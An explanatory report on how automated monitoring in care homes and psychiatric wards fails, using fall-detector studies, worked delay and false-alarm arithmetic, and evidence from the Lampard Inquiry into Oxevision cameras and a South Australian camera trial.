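# When an automated system decides whether a human carer is needed: how it fails and what must stand behind it

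## What changes when a machine decides whether a carer comes

Remote monitoring in health and social care means watching over people by sensor, camera, telephone or software, in place of a person in the room or alongside one. In the older arrangement, a night worker in a care home looks in at each door, a nurse on a ward checks each patient at set intervals, and a home-care worker notices that nobody has used the kettle. Each of them decides, mostly without thinking of it as a decision, whether someone needs help now. Automated systems have taken over part of that decision. A wall sensor raises an alarm after a fall. A recorded voice telephones people who live alone and asks how they are. A chatbot advises someone with a symptom whether to see a clinician, and a scoring formula sets how many hours of care a disabled person gets at home. Home monitoring alone is already common. Rosie Taylor's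 article in The Independent, *I track my mum, 86, with an AI monitor*, reports that at least two in five British adult social care providers use it.

One reason for automating night checks is that the population is ageing. The European Union had 31 older people for every 100 of working age in 2019, and *To Have One Extra Eye* (Rönning, Svanholm and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection of 54 for 2060. Another reason is that a carer who opens the door at night to check on someone may wake them. Finally, a mishap between two rounds can go undiscovered for a long time, according to *Nocturnal digital surveillance in aged populations*, a systematic review.

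Human checking also fails, so the fair comparison for any machine is with the checking it replaces. But a machine's failure can be harder to notice. If a night worker skips a round, a colleague may notice, and another round follows in two hours. When a sensor stops working, the screen can look the same as it does on a quiet night. A silent error is a failure that produces no signal, so nobody knows that help was needed or that the system has stopped working.

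In Medway, in south-east England, a council-owned company called Kyndi fits homes with smart light bulbs from a startup, Circadacare. The Royal Academy of Engineering described the system after a public discussion with the people who make and install it. The bulb imitates daylight, bright in the morning and warm in the evening, to steady the sleep of people with dementia. It also contains sensors for sound, temperature, humidity, light and motion. Software records what is normal for each person and flags departures from it, so a chronic cough raises no alert but a cough that becomes more frequent at night does. Some alerts go to carers at once and others wait for a morning summary. A person always decides what an alert means. One night the sensors picked up sounds of distress, and the carer who came found a woman leaning out of bed towards a television remote she had dropped. The Academy's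 account gives no figure for emergencies that raised no alert.

### From sensor to bedside

Six steps must all work for a carer to reach someone who needs help. A sensor registers something, software classifies it, for example as a fall or as a person sitting down, and the result passes a threshold that somebody chose. An alert then goes to a telephone or a control room, a person acknowledges it, and a person arrives. A missed emergency is a real emergency that the system does not report, and a false alarm is an alert when nobody needs help. The detection delay is the time between the start of an emergency and the moment a person who can help knows of it.

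If each of the six links works 98 times in 100, independently of the others, all six work together only about 89 times in 100. Min and Min (2026), in *AI in Long-Term Care*, likewise point out that an accurate fall detector is not a safeguard if the staff who should verify its alerts lack the time or the authority, or if nobody is responsible for responding.

Sensors cover only part of a room. In the 32-apartment Swedish nursing home where Rönning and colleagues interviewed 28 staff, one resident walked into a blind spot and began fiddling with his refrigerator while the staff wondered where he had gone. The staff then set sensors to raise an alarm after a period of inactivity in part of the room. Carers also had to check in when they entered an apartment, so that their own movements did not set off the alarm, and check out by pausing at the door as they left. A less visible problem was that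 the alarm stayed off if a carer forgot to check out. Min and Min want care homes to track missing data and never to treat it as an absence of risk. Alarm engineers use a similar method called link supervision, in which a system sends a regular test signal and raises an alarm if the signal doesn't arrive.

Automated systems can misclassify events in odd ways. The Swedish staff worried that the software would mistake a cat jumping off a bed for a falling resident, or a falling resident for a cat. *TaFall* (2026), a test of a fall detector that works from body heat, records a false alarm in which the software mistook a warm patch on the bed for a body after the person had left the frame. Laboratory scores are a poor guide to such errors. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a scoping review, lists a wearable device that achieved 100% accuracy, but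 in a test on 35 falls acted out by seven participants.

Real falls are harder. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, put depth cameras on the ceilings of a Japanese facility for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. Two researchers, who did not know what the software or the staff had recorded, then went through all the video, 6,272 hours of it, and confirmed 74 falls. The software had caught 39, or 52.7%. After an update, and with different residents, it caught 23 of 34, or 67.6%. Only six people contributed falls, so the figures could look quite different elsewhere. But the staff had recorded just 21 of the 74, and anyone inclined to dismiss the camera should look at that number too. (Some residents may have got up again before anyone arrived.)

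Whoever sets the alarm threshold has to know enough about the resident to choose it well. *Towards successful digital transformation through co-creation* describes a residential home for people with dementia where the nurses responsible for each resident set the alarms. These nurses worked days and did not know what their residents did at night. The settings stayed poor until the night staff took over setting them.

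The alert then has to reach someone who can help. On 2 September 2026 an 85-year-old woman in an assisted-living flat in Singapore fell in the shower and pressed the emergency button. A voice answered and she waited, then dragged herself to the front door and called out until a neighbour noticed. The Straits Times' *85-year-old in Bukit Batok care home did not get help after fall* reported that the operator later found a technical fault that may have affected the transmission to its staff. Her daughter thinks an answering machine took the call. With some devices, whether an alert reaches anyone else depends on the contract. Infor.pl's *AI aniołem stróżem seniora?*, a Polish guide to home fall detectors, describes an American radar device, the Cherish Home Hub, that notifies a response centre, carers and family only if the customer pays for a monitoring subscription.

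Acknowledgement depends on an escalation path, a fixed sequence of steps, each with a time limit, by which a warning reaches a person who can act. The Swedish home has part of one. Critical alarms go to every carer's telephone, and ordinary alarms go to the carers who chose that group of apartments at the start of the shift. At night, all 32 apartments form a single group. This works only if the telephones are on. In January 2026, a resident of a care home run by the company Attendo in Espoo, Finland, raised the alarm on a safety wristband 11 times within an hour and died. The telephones that receive the alarms were off, according to Demokraatti's *Järkyttävä kuolemantapaus Attendon hoivakodissa* (2026), and Attendo called it a serious neglect of duty.

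A human fallback (the people who take over when the system fails, is unsure or raises an alert) can respond promptly, with the time and skill to help, and still be unable to get into the home. Norra Halland's *Nycklarna fungerade inte* describes how Swedish carers went to a home after a silent alarm and found that the key safe would not open and their own keys did not work. They rang the manager on call, then a locksmith, who could not help, then the emergency number. The operator told them to break a window, but they could find nothing to break it with. Ambulance, fire service and police were on their way when the resident, who was perfectly well, woke, saw the blue lights and opened the door.

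### Adding, spacing out, replacing

How much any of these failures matters depends on what else would have found the person. A monitoring system can add to human checks, so that staff keep doing their rounds and the sensor covers the gaps between them. It can also make the checks less frequent or replace them.

Medical researchers draw a similar distinction for new diagnostic tests. *Targeted test evaluation* defines an add-on test as one that follows the existing test, a replacement as one that takes its place, and a triage test as one that comes first and determines who gets the existing test. An alarm that determines which residents get a visit is a triage test in this sense, and it is the only check on residents it does not flag.

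Where two checks remain, the second helps less if it tends to miss the same cases as the first. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a guide to reporting such studies, notes that a pathway can count a case as found if either test is positive, but that researchers might consider dropping one test if the two sets of results are strongly correlated. A night worker who checks on a resident by looking at the picture from the same sensor has the sensor's blind spot, which opening the door would avoid.

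All three roles occur in practice, and the lighter ones have benefits. *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* describes homes where cameras made night observation rounds unnecessary. Staff disturbed residents less, and the residents slept better with fewer sedatives. South West London ICB's *AI in care homes to reduce falls and hospital stays* cites a pilot with 75% fewer unnecessary physical checks at night. Taylor reports that a home-monitoring system called Lilli let a service cut 2,400 hours of routine visits and take on 12 more people with the same staff. She also quotes Henry Collingham, a dementia design researcher, who worries that a system looking for one set of flags will miss other signs, such as a change in the voice of someone who still opens the fridge as usual.

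A system's role can also change without anyone announcing it. For example, a home buys the sensor as an addition, a night post later falls vacant, and the manager sees that nothing seems to go wrong.

### Fifty residents, one night

In an invented example, a care home has 50 residents, and carers make a round every 2 hours during a 10-hour night. Suppose that falls happen at random times, that a resident who falls stays on the floor until found, and that each round finds everyone who has fallen. A carer then finds a fallen resident after 60 minutes on average, half the gap between rounds, and after 2 hours at most.

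Now the home stops the rounds and installs a sensor that catches 90% of falls and brings help in 7 minutes. The falls it misses are not found until morning, 5 hours later on average. The average delay drops to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 300, or about 36 minutes, which a manager's report would show as a 40% improvement. But the share of falls that go unfound for more than 2 hours rises from zero under the old rounds to 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, because this now happens with every missed fall in the first 8 hours of the night.

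If the home also keeps its rounds, residents whose falls the system misses wait 60 minutes on average, and the average across all falls is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 60, or about 12 minutes. Spacing the rounds out, here to a single one in the middle of the night, gives an average wait between those for keeping the rounds and dropping them.

| Arrangement (invented home) | Average delay | Longest delay | Falls unfound for over 2 hours |
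| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds every 2 hours, no sensor | 60 min | 2 h | 0% |
| Sensor, no rounds | 36 min | 10 h | 8% |
| Sensor, one round at mid-night | 21 min | 5 h | 6% |
| Sensor, rounds every 2 hours | 12 min | 2 h | 0% |

The 90% detection rate is generous, since Kamo and colleagues measured 67.6% after the software update. At that rate, the average delay without rounds would be about 102 minutes, and a quarter of falls would go unfound for over 2 hours. With rounds, the average would be 24 minutes. On these assumptions, a sensor without rounds finds falls sooner than rounds without a sensor, even on average, only if it catches more than about 82% of them. The example is generous about rounds too. A real carer glancing through a dark doorway can think a resident who has fallen on the far side of the bed is asleep, though she gets another chance two hours later.

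A fall detector acts after the fall, so delay is the right thing to measure here. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a systematic review covering hospitals and long-term care, found no confirmation that detection systems reduce falls or fall-related injuries.

### One alert in 112

Nursing-home residents each fall about 1.7 times a year, according to *Robots in Nursing Homes*. If falls are spread evenly over the day, a home with 50 residents would have roughly 0.1 falls in a 10-hour night. The hypothetical sensor, which catches 90% of falls, would therefore raise 0.09 real alerts a night, or about one every 11 nights.

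Suppose that it also raises 0.2 false alarms per resident per night. That is only one every five nights for each resident, but 10 a night, or one an hour, for the whole home. Of the 10.09 alerts a night, 0.09 are real, or about 1 in 112. Staff who answer that many false alarms may start to respond slowly or not at all, which is called alert fatigue.

The Japanese cameras did far better than this, with 45.3% of alerts real, mostly because the residents fell so often. Each fell about once every three and a half days, some 60 times the nursing-home average. The published figures work out at 47 false alerts in 6,272 hours, or 0.18 per resident per day, close to the invented rate. If the same camera, with the same rates of detection and false alarms, were used for residents who fall 1.7 times a year, about 1 alert in 74 would be real.

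False-alarm rates in per cent hide all this, because a percentage depends on what the engineers count. *TaFall* warns that a rate of 2% can mean dozens of needless alerts a day and reports 0.00126% for its own detector in real rooms. That lower rate would mean one false alarm in 55 days for a device that makes one judgement a minute, but eleven a day for a device that makes ten judgements a second. *costream* (2025), a protocol for testing wearable detectors, therefore runs them on a continuous stream and measures detection delay and false alarms per hour of monitoring. In 6 of 20 configurations, the method that performed best on the stream was different from the one that performed best in the usual test on pre-cut clips of the same data.

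Missed falls are even rarer than real alerts. The invented home has one every hundred nights on average, so the chance that the first hundred nights pass without any is better than one in three. Staff can easily take that quiet as proof that the sensor works, and then check less because a machine is checking, which is automation complacency. They can't discover the mistake from the alarm log, because a missed fall leaves no entry in it. Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring*, took their fall events from the alarm records of cameras in US hospitals. They needed a separate, human-annotated benchmark to test how well the software detected events, and they called the results a material limitation.

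### When to send someone

Is 1 real alert in 112 too few? That depends on what a visit costs and what a miss costs. Let p be the probability, given the sensor data, that there is an emergency. Sending a carer costs c whether or not anyone needs her: her time, the sleep she disturbs, the residents she leaves. Not sending her costs nothing if all is well and L if there is an emergency, so on average it costs p × L. Sending is the better choice when c is less than p × L, that is, when

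p > c / L.

A home should send a carer when the probability of an emergency exceeds the harm of a needless visit divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 0.1%. In the invented home, the probability of an emergency after an alert is 0.9%, so a carer should answer every alert if a miss is more than 112 times as bad as a needless visit. Most people would say it is. A large number of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that the threshold is wrong.

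The formula treats c as fixed, but it isn't. The tenth false alarm of the night does more harm than the first, because it takes a tired carer away from someone else and makes her less willing to answer the eleventh. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, Circadacare chose to err towards false alarms, then worked out with care teams how many they could tolerate, when, and in what form.

The same arithmetic supports a reasonable case against rounds. Five rounds of 50 residents mean 250 looks into rooms a night. At 0.1 falls a night, that is one fall per 2,500 looks. Once the sensor is in place and catches nine falls in ten, it is one fall that the sensor missed per 25,000 looks. A manager with too few staff will notice this. But a look through a door takes little effort, and the carer sees things other than falls. The figure of one in 25,000 also assumes that the sensor is working.

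### One fault, fifty residents

A single fault in an automated system can remove protection from many people at once, which is called correlated failure. If a server that covers 50 residents fails, all of them are unprotected until somebody notices, whereas a tired carer who walks past one door leaves only one resident unchecked.

The average number of unprotected residents doesn't show whether lapses are independent or share a cause. Suppose each resident in a 50-person home has a 1% chance of being unprotected on any given night. Either way, the average is half a resident a night. If the lapses are independent, the home will rarely have more than two people unprotected on the same night. If they all come from one server, all 50 will be unprotected together, on average one night in 100. Human care can fail this way too, because a lone night worker who falls ill leaves every resident unprotected.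 But a colleague can find her, and the day shift certainly will when it arrives.

A fault that extends beyond a single building affects more people. In August 2023 an external fault stopped some of the personal alarms in the London borough of Tower Hamlets. Once the service was back, the council asked everyone with an alarm to press it as a test, and warned that the volume of tests might slow the connections. Waltham Forest Council's *Telecare alarm issue* records another outage nearby, and in both cases the council at least knew that the alarms had failed.

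MTV Uutiset's *IL: Vanhusten yöhälytyksiä ei kuultu* (2026), a Finnish news report based on documents that the newspaper Iltalehti obtained, says that night-time alarms in the Attendo home in Espoo went unheard for more than a year before the problem came to light in March 2025. The night staff had not logged in properly to a new alarm system, so the alarms reached no one, even though no server had failed. The regional care authority judged that residents' safety at night had been at risk throughout that time. Attendo gave the staff extra training, and the home's manager checked for a month that they followed the instructions. The resident who raised the alarm 11 times died in the same home the following January, and police are investigating a suspected negligent homicide.

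## Camera monitoring on psychiatric wards in England

Unlike the night alarms in Espoo, which reached no one, alarms in Essex, in the east of England, did reach the psychiatric wards, but at least once somebody turned one off without anyone checking on the patient. The alarms came from Oxevision, a bedroom camera with software made by Oxehealth, now called LIO. About half of the NHS trusts (public healthcare bodies) that provide mental health care in England use it, according to evidence heard by the Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex between 2000 and 2023. The inquiry's hearings have brought out usage logs, written procedures and sworn evidence from managers, which make it possible to trace what happens after an alert sounds.

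### What the camera measures

An Oxevision unit sits above the patient's bed, where the wall meets the ceiling, and has an infrared-sensitive camera and infrared lights. Staff can use it to take a patient's pulse and breathing rate without touching or waking them. Elspeth Devanney, director of nursing and quality at Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust in northern England, described the process to the Inquiry. A member of staff stands outside the bedroom with a tablet, taps the tile for that room and sees a clear video picture. The patient has to be still. Coloured blobs appear on the picture, and once the member of staff confirms that they are all on the patient's body, the two readings appear. According to figures the Inquiry's barrister put to Devanney, the software can read a pulse between 50 and 130 beats a minute and a breathing rate between 8 and 39 breaths a minute.

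Devanney confirmed that the system sends no alert when vital signs change. A patient who stops breathing in bed would therefore not set off a vital-signs alarm, though anyone who hears that a camera measures breathing on the ward could easily assume otherwise. The software also cannot read a pulse of 40, which is outside its range.

The alerts come from a separate function that tracks movement. Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (EPUT), the trust at the centre of the Lampard Inquiry (2025), described it at a hearing in October 2025. The software can raise a visible and audible alert when a patient gets out of bed, stays in the doorway or leaves the room, or when a second person comes in. It also raises one when a patient has been in the en suite bathroom for more than three minutes. The camera can't see into the bathroom, so this alert is based only on the patient having gone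 out of view.

Under EPUT's written procedure, staff can look at a blurred live picture for up to 15 seconds during an alert, but the picture does not replace a visit, and they may reset the alert only after assessing the patient in person. The Inquiry's barrister found a similar instruction in a 2021 version of the procedure.

Routine observations are also supposed to be done in person. At EPUT, level 1 observation requires staff to know where the patient is, and level 2 requires them to check on the patient at least four times an hour, at irregular intervals. Zephan Trent, the executive director who oversees the trust's digital services, told the Inquiry that even at night a member of staff should go to the bedroom door. A reading taken from the nurses' office does not count as an observation.

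On paper, Oxevision was an addition to human checks, but the financial case for it sometimes relied on reducing them. In August 2019 Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys drew up a business case for the system, with Oxehealth named as a co-author. Safety, quality and patient experience come first in the document, but the expected benefits also include savings on agency and temporary staff from fewer enhanced observations (the more frequent or constant checks on patients at higher risk). A trust can't make that saving if the camera only adds to the checks staff already do.

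### The afternoon of 6 July 2022

Morgan-Rose Hart, who was autistic and at high risk of self-harm, had just turned 18 when she moved from children's services to Chelmer Ward, an adult ward that EPUT runs in Harlow. In her three weeks there, staff reduced her observations from constant to hourly, according to *Morgan-Rose Hart* by Doughty Street Chambers, whose barrister represented her mother. In *Morgan-Rose Hart*, the coroner, Hayes (2023), gives clock times for most events on the afternoon of 6 July. The times marked "about" below are inferred from the hourly schedule and the three-minute rule.

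| Time | Event | Since the last in-person check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:06 | A member of staff checks Hart in person for the last time | 0 |
| about 15:06 | An hourly check falls due, and nobody makes it | 1 h |
| about 15:28 or earlier | Hart goes into her bathroom | 1 h 22 min |
| 15:31 | Somebody resets the bathroom alert, and nobody visits | 1 h 25 min |
| about 16:06 | Another hourly check falls due, and nobody makes it | 2 h |
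| 16:20:37 | Staff find her unresponsive on the bathroom floor | 2 h 14 min |
| 16:27 | Paramedics arrive and take over from staff | 2 h 21 min |

She died in hospital on 12 July.

Accounts of her death give both 50 minutes and more than two hours as the time she was left alone, and both are right. The 50 minutes run from the reset of the alert until staff found her, and the 2 hours 14 minutes from the last in-person check. (The barristers' account has "more than 50 minutes" after the reset. The coroner's times make it a little less, but Hart had already been in the bathroom for at least three minutes by then.)

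The jury found that she harmed herself during those 50 minutes. If so, a member of staff who had gone to the bathroom when the alert sounded would have reached her before she did so. Staff relying on the hourly checks might not have reached her in time, even if they had kept exactly to the schedule. They would have seen her at about 15:06, before she went into the bathroom, and again at about 16:06, some 35 minutes after the reset. The alert sounded when it should have, and it covered a gap between the human checks.

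Staff had another chance to respond after somebody reset the alert. They tried several times to take Hart's vital signs through Oxevision but could not, because the tile for her room was amber, which meant that she was in the bathroom. That information was correct and worrying, but nobody acted on it.

Who reset the alert remains unknown. Staff borrowed one another's security passes, and a visitor's pass issued that day could open the nursing office. Staff also entered observations after 14:06 that had not taken place, and nurses in charge signed off observation sheets that recorded no therapeutic contact. About two weeks after the death, a matron heard that staff had not carried out observations properly, and a review of the ward's CCTV then showed that several of that afternoon's entries could not be true. Oxevision overwrites its own clear footage after 24 hours, so that footage would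 have been unavailable by then unless somebody had asked for it promptly.

The jury concluded that Hart died by misadventure, contributed to by neglect. It also found that ward staff were observing patients mainly through Oxevision, against the trust's policy. Most of them had no training in the system, according to Doughty Street Chambers. Hayes wrote that staff entries on the observation sheets should have raised concern that some staff were using the camera instead of face-to-face checks. This was still a concern when she reported, 17 months after the death.

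### Elise Sebastian and Michael Nolan

There had been a warning when Elise Sebastian died on 19 April 2021, aged 16, two months after EPUT introduced Oxevision on her ward. Trent agreed at the October 2025 hearing that her death had revealed that staff were muting alerts or turning down the volume. In her case, he said, the volume on the monitor was off, so nobody heard the system's alarm.

Here too the detector raised the alarm, but what went wrong afterwards was not simply the fault of the staff. The handheld tablets, a second route for the alert, were not working because of poor wi-fi and, Trent believed, a software problem. Link supervision would have shown that the tablets had dropped out, but it would have missed the problem with the monitor, which could have passed every connection test while making no sound.

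The next month, the board that ran the project at EPUT looked into locking the volume of the fixed monitors at 75% and found no practical way to do it. The tablets' volume is preset to 75%, and staff cannot change it.

Michael Nolan died on 10 July 2022, four days after Hart's collapse. His inquest concluded that the training on Oxevision was inadequate because it had not made clear to staff that the system did not replace face-to-face observation and engagement. The Inquiry's barrister said that three inquests, Nolan's, Sebastian's and Hart's, had involved staff muting or resetting alarms, and asked whether EPUT had left one problem unsolved for 15 months. Trent replied that there were two problems, because nobody could hear the alarm in Sebastian's case, whereas in the later case it was audible and staff reset it without attending.

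The distinction is fair, and it explains why work on the volume after the first death did nothing to prevent the next. But it does little to excuse the trust. The 2021 procedure already included the instruction to visit before resetting, and EPUT accepts that it should have supervised the use of the system more closely from the start, particularly to deal with alert fatigue.

### An alert every five to nine minutes

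EPUT (2024) told the coroner in February 2024 that it had changed the bathroom alert to return every three minutes until the patient leaves, however often staff reset it. On that setting, the alert for Hart would have returned about 16 times between 15:31 and 16:20. The trust also replaced the words "mute alert" with "reset alert", began retraining all clinical staff, introduced electronic observation records on every ward and had managers carry out spot checks.

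The reply cites data from Datix, the software in which staff report incidents, as evidence that staff were now following the policy. It states that the data showed staff were responding to alerts, with no resulting harm. This is weak evidence, because if someone resets an alert from the office and the patient is only having a long shower, there is no harm and nothing to report. Staff on Chelmer Ward had presumably reset alerts this way many times before 6 July without consequence.

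A usage report from July 2024, five months after the reply, covers a month on Ardleigh Ward, an 18-bed ward for women. The system produced between 159 and 269 alerts a day, or one every five to nine minutes on average. Some may be repeats of the same bathroom alert, since the new setting was in place by then. If staff answered each alert with a two-minute visit, the alerts on the busiest day would have taken about nine hours of staff time.

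On each day of that month, staff reset between 59% and 86% of the alerts within 15 seconds. That is not long to hear an alert, walk to a bedroom, check that the patient is safe and tap the screen. Trent pointed out that staff may be standing near the patient with a tablet, or may have checked on them a moment earlier. He also accepted that staff may sometimes have reset alerts before checking on the patient, or without checking at all.

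The log doesn't show which of these happened. It records when somebody reset an alert, and Trent knew of no box in which staff must confirm that they went in person. A ward's figures would be the same whether everyone happened to be close by or nobody ever went. Allowing resets only at the bedroom door would remove the ambiguity, but staff would have to walk further for every false alarm.

The figures for vital signs raise a similar doubt. Staff on Ardleigh tried to take a reading 35,665 times that month and succeeded 9,413 times, or in about a quarter of attempts. On 28 June alone they tried 2,219 times, or 123 times per bed, about once every 12 minutes. Three quarters of that day's attempts were between 8 am and 8 pm, although the usual argument for the function is that it lets patients sleep. Each attempt gives staff a clear view of the room for up to 15 seconds.

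The Inquiry's barrister suggested that staff might be using the function as closed-circuit television. The rate is close to that of level 2 observations, which staff must make in person at least four times an hour. But Oxehealth says the reading should work first time when a patient is lying in bed with skin visible, so restless patients would also produce many failed attempts. When the chair asked whether anyone had worked out the cause on any particular ward, Trent did not know of a detailed analysis. In May 2025 the trust rewrote its procedure to explicitly rule out such extra viewing, and it now requires staff to document any additional observation made this way.

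In November 2023, before most of the changes, a patient on Chelmer Ward, where Hart had been, wrote, "Staff looking at oxyhealth all day is not nursing how it used to be." The patient added that the ward needed more staff during the day.

### What speaks for the camera

Observation without a camera also fails, as Hart's falsified records show. In spring 2022 Dawn Low, a reporter for the television programme *Dispatches*, worked undercover as a healthcare assistant on four EPUT wards and units. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *Opening Statement of Counsel to the Inquiry* (2026), her evidence includes accounts of agency staff sleeping during observations and of others using their phones while supervising high-risk patients.

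The electronic records that come with Oxevision address part of this. When a patient is on level 2, the tablet prompts staff if 15 minutes have passed since the last observation, and it marks any entry made after that as retrospective. Trent said that a manager in the trust's child and adolescent services noticed almost immediately that a colleague was missing observations, and corrected it. The false paper entries about Hart came to light only weeks later. Trent also claimed that staff cannot falsify a record on the tablet. That is true of the time of the entry, but nothing he described would stop someone from entering, on time, an observation they had not made.

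Staff have told Trent more than once that the system helped them save lives and respond faster to incidents. It has also helped to identify sleep apnoea through an abnormal trend in a patient's night-time breathing. In interim results from a study that EPUT commissioned with Anglia Ruskin University, 65% of patients and 81% of staff called such camera systems useful. Among patients, 62% reported a positive effect on feeling safe and 61% reported a negative effect on privacy.

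Not all staff agree. Louise Borton, who has worked as a ward manager and matron in Basildon, told the Inquiry that Oxevision "negatively impacted inpatient mental health care".

### Where the 44% comes from

The best-known figure in favour of the system is a 44% reduction in self-harm in bedrooms, from a study at Coventry and Warwickshire Partnership NHS Trust by Ndebele and colleagues (2024). They compared one women's ward and one men's ward, before and after the cameras were installed, with control wards that had no cameras, and counted incidents from routine staff reports. Employees of Oxehealth took part in the study. In July 2026, two statisticians from the University of Oxford, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, criticised the study in detail for the Lampard Inquiry (2026).

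The rate of self-harm in bedrooms fell by 22% on the wards with cameras. The fall was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) included an increase as well as a decrease. The rate rose on the control wards, and the 44% figure combines the two changes.

Suppose that each group began with 100 incidents. The camera wards would then go from 100 to 78. For the relative reduction to come out at 44%, the control wards must have gone from 100 to about 139, because

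1 − 78 / 139 ≈ 0.44.

The calculation assumes that without cameras, incidents in the first group would also have risen to 139. If the control wards had stayed at 100, the same 78 incidents would have been a 22% reduction, and if the control wards had fallen to 78, there would have been no reduction.

An editorial by Chua and colleagues argues that comparing a fall on one ward with a rise on another exaggerates the benefit, and Christodoulou agreed. This goes too far as a general objection, since researchers include control wards to see what would have happened anyway. Donnelly's objection that there were too few wards is better. She would have been more impressed by the 22% if self-harm had risen across a large number of control wards, because she would then have had good reason to expect a rise on the camera wards too. With so few wards, a handful of patients or a staffing problem could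 have caused the increase, and nobody has explained it. The researchers chose control wards with similar patients, size and ways of working, but they did not assign the cameras at random.

The other studies are no stronger. An earlier study by Ndebele and colleagues (2022) followed one intensive care ward for men, with 12 bedrooms and 31 patients, for a year before and a year after installation. It found fewer assaults and less use of rapid tranquillisation (fast-acting medication to calm a patient), but it had no control group, and two of its authors worked for Oxehealth. Wright and Singh reported fewer night-time falls on two dementia wards. Hours of enhanced observation there fell by 71%, but the trust had changed its policy during the study, and Wright and Singh declined to analyse the drop further.

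Kekic and colleagues pooled results from several trusts in 2023, and the journal later retracted the paper. Some of the authors worked for Oxehealth and had stated this in their affiliations but not in the conflicts of interest section. The reviewers saw no names or affiliations, so they never learned of it. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors. An extended version with incident data from six trusts appeared in 2026. Including more trusts helps with small numbers, but a pooled result is reliable only if the studies are similar enough to combine.

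Donnelly said that a manufacturer's involvement does not by itself make a study bad, and that drug companies take part in many good ones. Those trials are protected by an analysis plan fixed in advance and an analyst who does not know which group had the treatment.

The two statisticians reviewed 45 papers and concluded that the evidence gives "only limited and cautious support" for Oxevision and related systems on mental health wards. None of the papers was a randomised trial. Donnelly said a trial could randomly assign patients, rooms or whole wards. Its designers would have to decide whether staff on the camera wards visit patients as often as before or replace some visits with camera checks. A good result for one arrangement would be little evidence for the other. According to the jury's findings, Chelmer Ward's policy set out one arrangement, but its staff followed the other.

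### Same camera, different jobs

Other trusts have drawn different conclusions from the same limited evidence. At Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, Devanney said, staff use the vital-signs function mainly at night, for patients on general observation who agree to it, because the hourly rounds disturb their sleep. The reading replaces a more disruptive check, but a member of staff still walks to the bedroom door to take it. Staff may also use the function when they cannot safely take readings by hand, for example in seclusion, where they keep a very disturbed patient apart from others.

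The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) covers four more trusts. East London NHS Foundation Trust has the cameras only in seclusion areas, as an extra safeguard, and says it must continue to guard against staff using them as a substitute for in-person observation. After NHS England, which oversees the health service, wrote to mental health providers about camera monitoring in September 2023, the trust reviewed its use of the cameras and found that it complied with the trust's own seclusion rules. South London and Maudsley used the system in a seclusion room and a single-patient unit, identified no problems, and stopped when those arrangements ended.

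Oxford Health was an early user, with the system in six rooms in 2017. In its report on the pilot, the trust complained that the supplier needed to be more open. It suspended testing twice, once until it had assurances about governance and security, but then continued. It expected to have the system on 25 of its 26 mental health wards by June 2026. Feedback from staff and patients was generally positive, though the trust's analysis of benefits was limited in scope and was hampered by the loss of some of its clinical computer systems.

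North East London NHS Foundation Trust's procedure described Oxevision as a safety net between observations, and by 2024 the cameras were in bedrooms on many of its wards. When the contract came up for renewal in 2025, the trust asked for a review. The reviewers found insufficient evidence that the system achieved its intended purpose and raised significant safety concerns, as well as doubts about consent and therapeutic care. The trust has since switched it off on most wards. It kept the cameras in seclusion rooms and in the suites where police bring people in a mental health crisis, although the reviewers had wanted to phase them out there too.

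Several of these trusts limit the camera to places where going in can be dangerous and where staff are already paying close attention to one person. That seems a sounder use than on a general ward, where staff have to keep track of 18 bedrooms alongside their other work. This judgement is based on how the work is organised, and no study has compared the two uses.

Where patients have to opt in, as at Oxford Health, some bedrooms may have a working camera and others not, so staff need to know which rooms the system covers. Consent also matters because the camera may itself harm some patients. Sophie Alderman, an EPUT patient, died in August 2022, and the Inquiry heard that what she took to be an Oxevision camera in her room may have caused or worsened severe paranoia. The infrared lights glow red all the time. Trent accepted that the trust should have anticipated the problem sooner. EPUT has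 asked Oxehealth about a shutter or another adjustment, and the company was redesigning the unit when he gave evidence.

In July 2026 the chair of the Lampard Inquiry (2026) directed the inquiry to examine the use of technology on wards again at its October hearing. The chair intends to consider the evidence from both hearings in detail after that.

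## Night monitoring in care homes: South Australia and England

The usage logs from Essex record how fast staff reset alerts, but not why. A trial in South Australia provides more evidence about the reasons, because the accounting firm PwC counted the false alerts and surveyed the staff as part of an outside evaluation. From March 2021 to March 2022, the state's health department, SA Health, ran cameras and microphones with recognition software at Northgate House, a specialist residential mental health service, and in the aged-care home at Mount Pleasant District Hospital.

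The software monitored for falls, requests for assistance, calls for help and screams. When it detected one, it sent a text message to an off-site monitoring centre, where an operator contacted the care staff. Alalouff reports in *AI video surveillance care home trial produced too many false alarms* that the operators did not look at any footage. They therefore could not tell a fall from a false alarm, and routing alerts through them only added delay.

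SA Health and the two homes expected about 10 false alerts a day. They got about three times as many, averaging one every 44 minutes. iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms* reports a total of more than 12,000 over the year, based on PwC's review.

### Kneeling carers

Many of the false alerts came from staff doing their jobs. Carers often crouch or go down on one knee when helping a resident to move, and the software classed this as a "sit-fall". According to PwC's review, quoted in InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*, the software detected the movements and sounds it had been programmed to detect, but could not reliably tell them apart from similar ones that are normal in a care home. Clutter and residents who called out often and loudly also set it off. For a time, it confused people with objects such as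 a coat over a chair.

The engineers spent four months calibrating the system and kept adjusting it afterwards. They turned down the microphones because the homes were noisy, added cameras to cover blind spots, acted out movements for the software to learn from and installed a series of patches. False alerts became less of a problem towards the end, but there were still a great many.

Staff paused the alerts 18 times because there were too many, according to the Australian news site Crikey. A pause stops real alerts along with false ones. In the final months staff could no longer respond to every alert. At least once, the detector correctly identified a resident's fall, as the one in Essex had, but staff did not respond to the alert.

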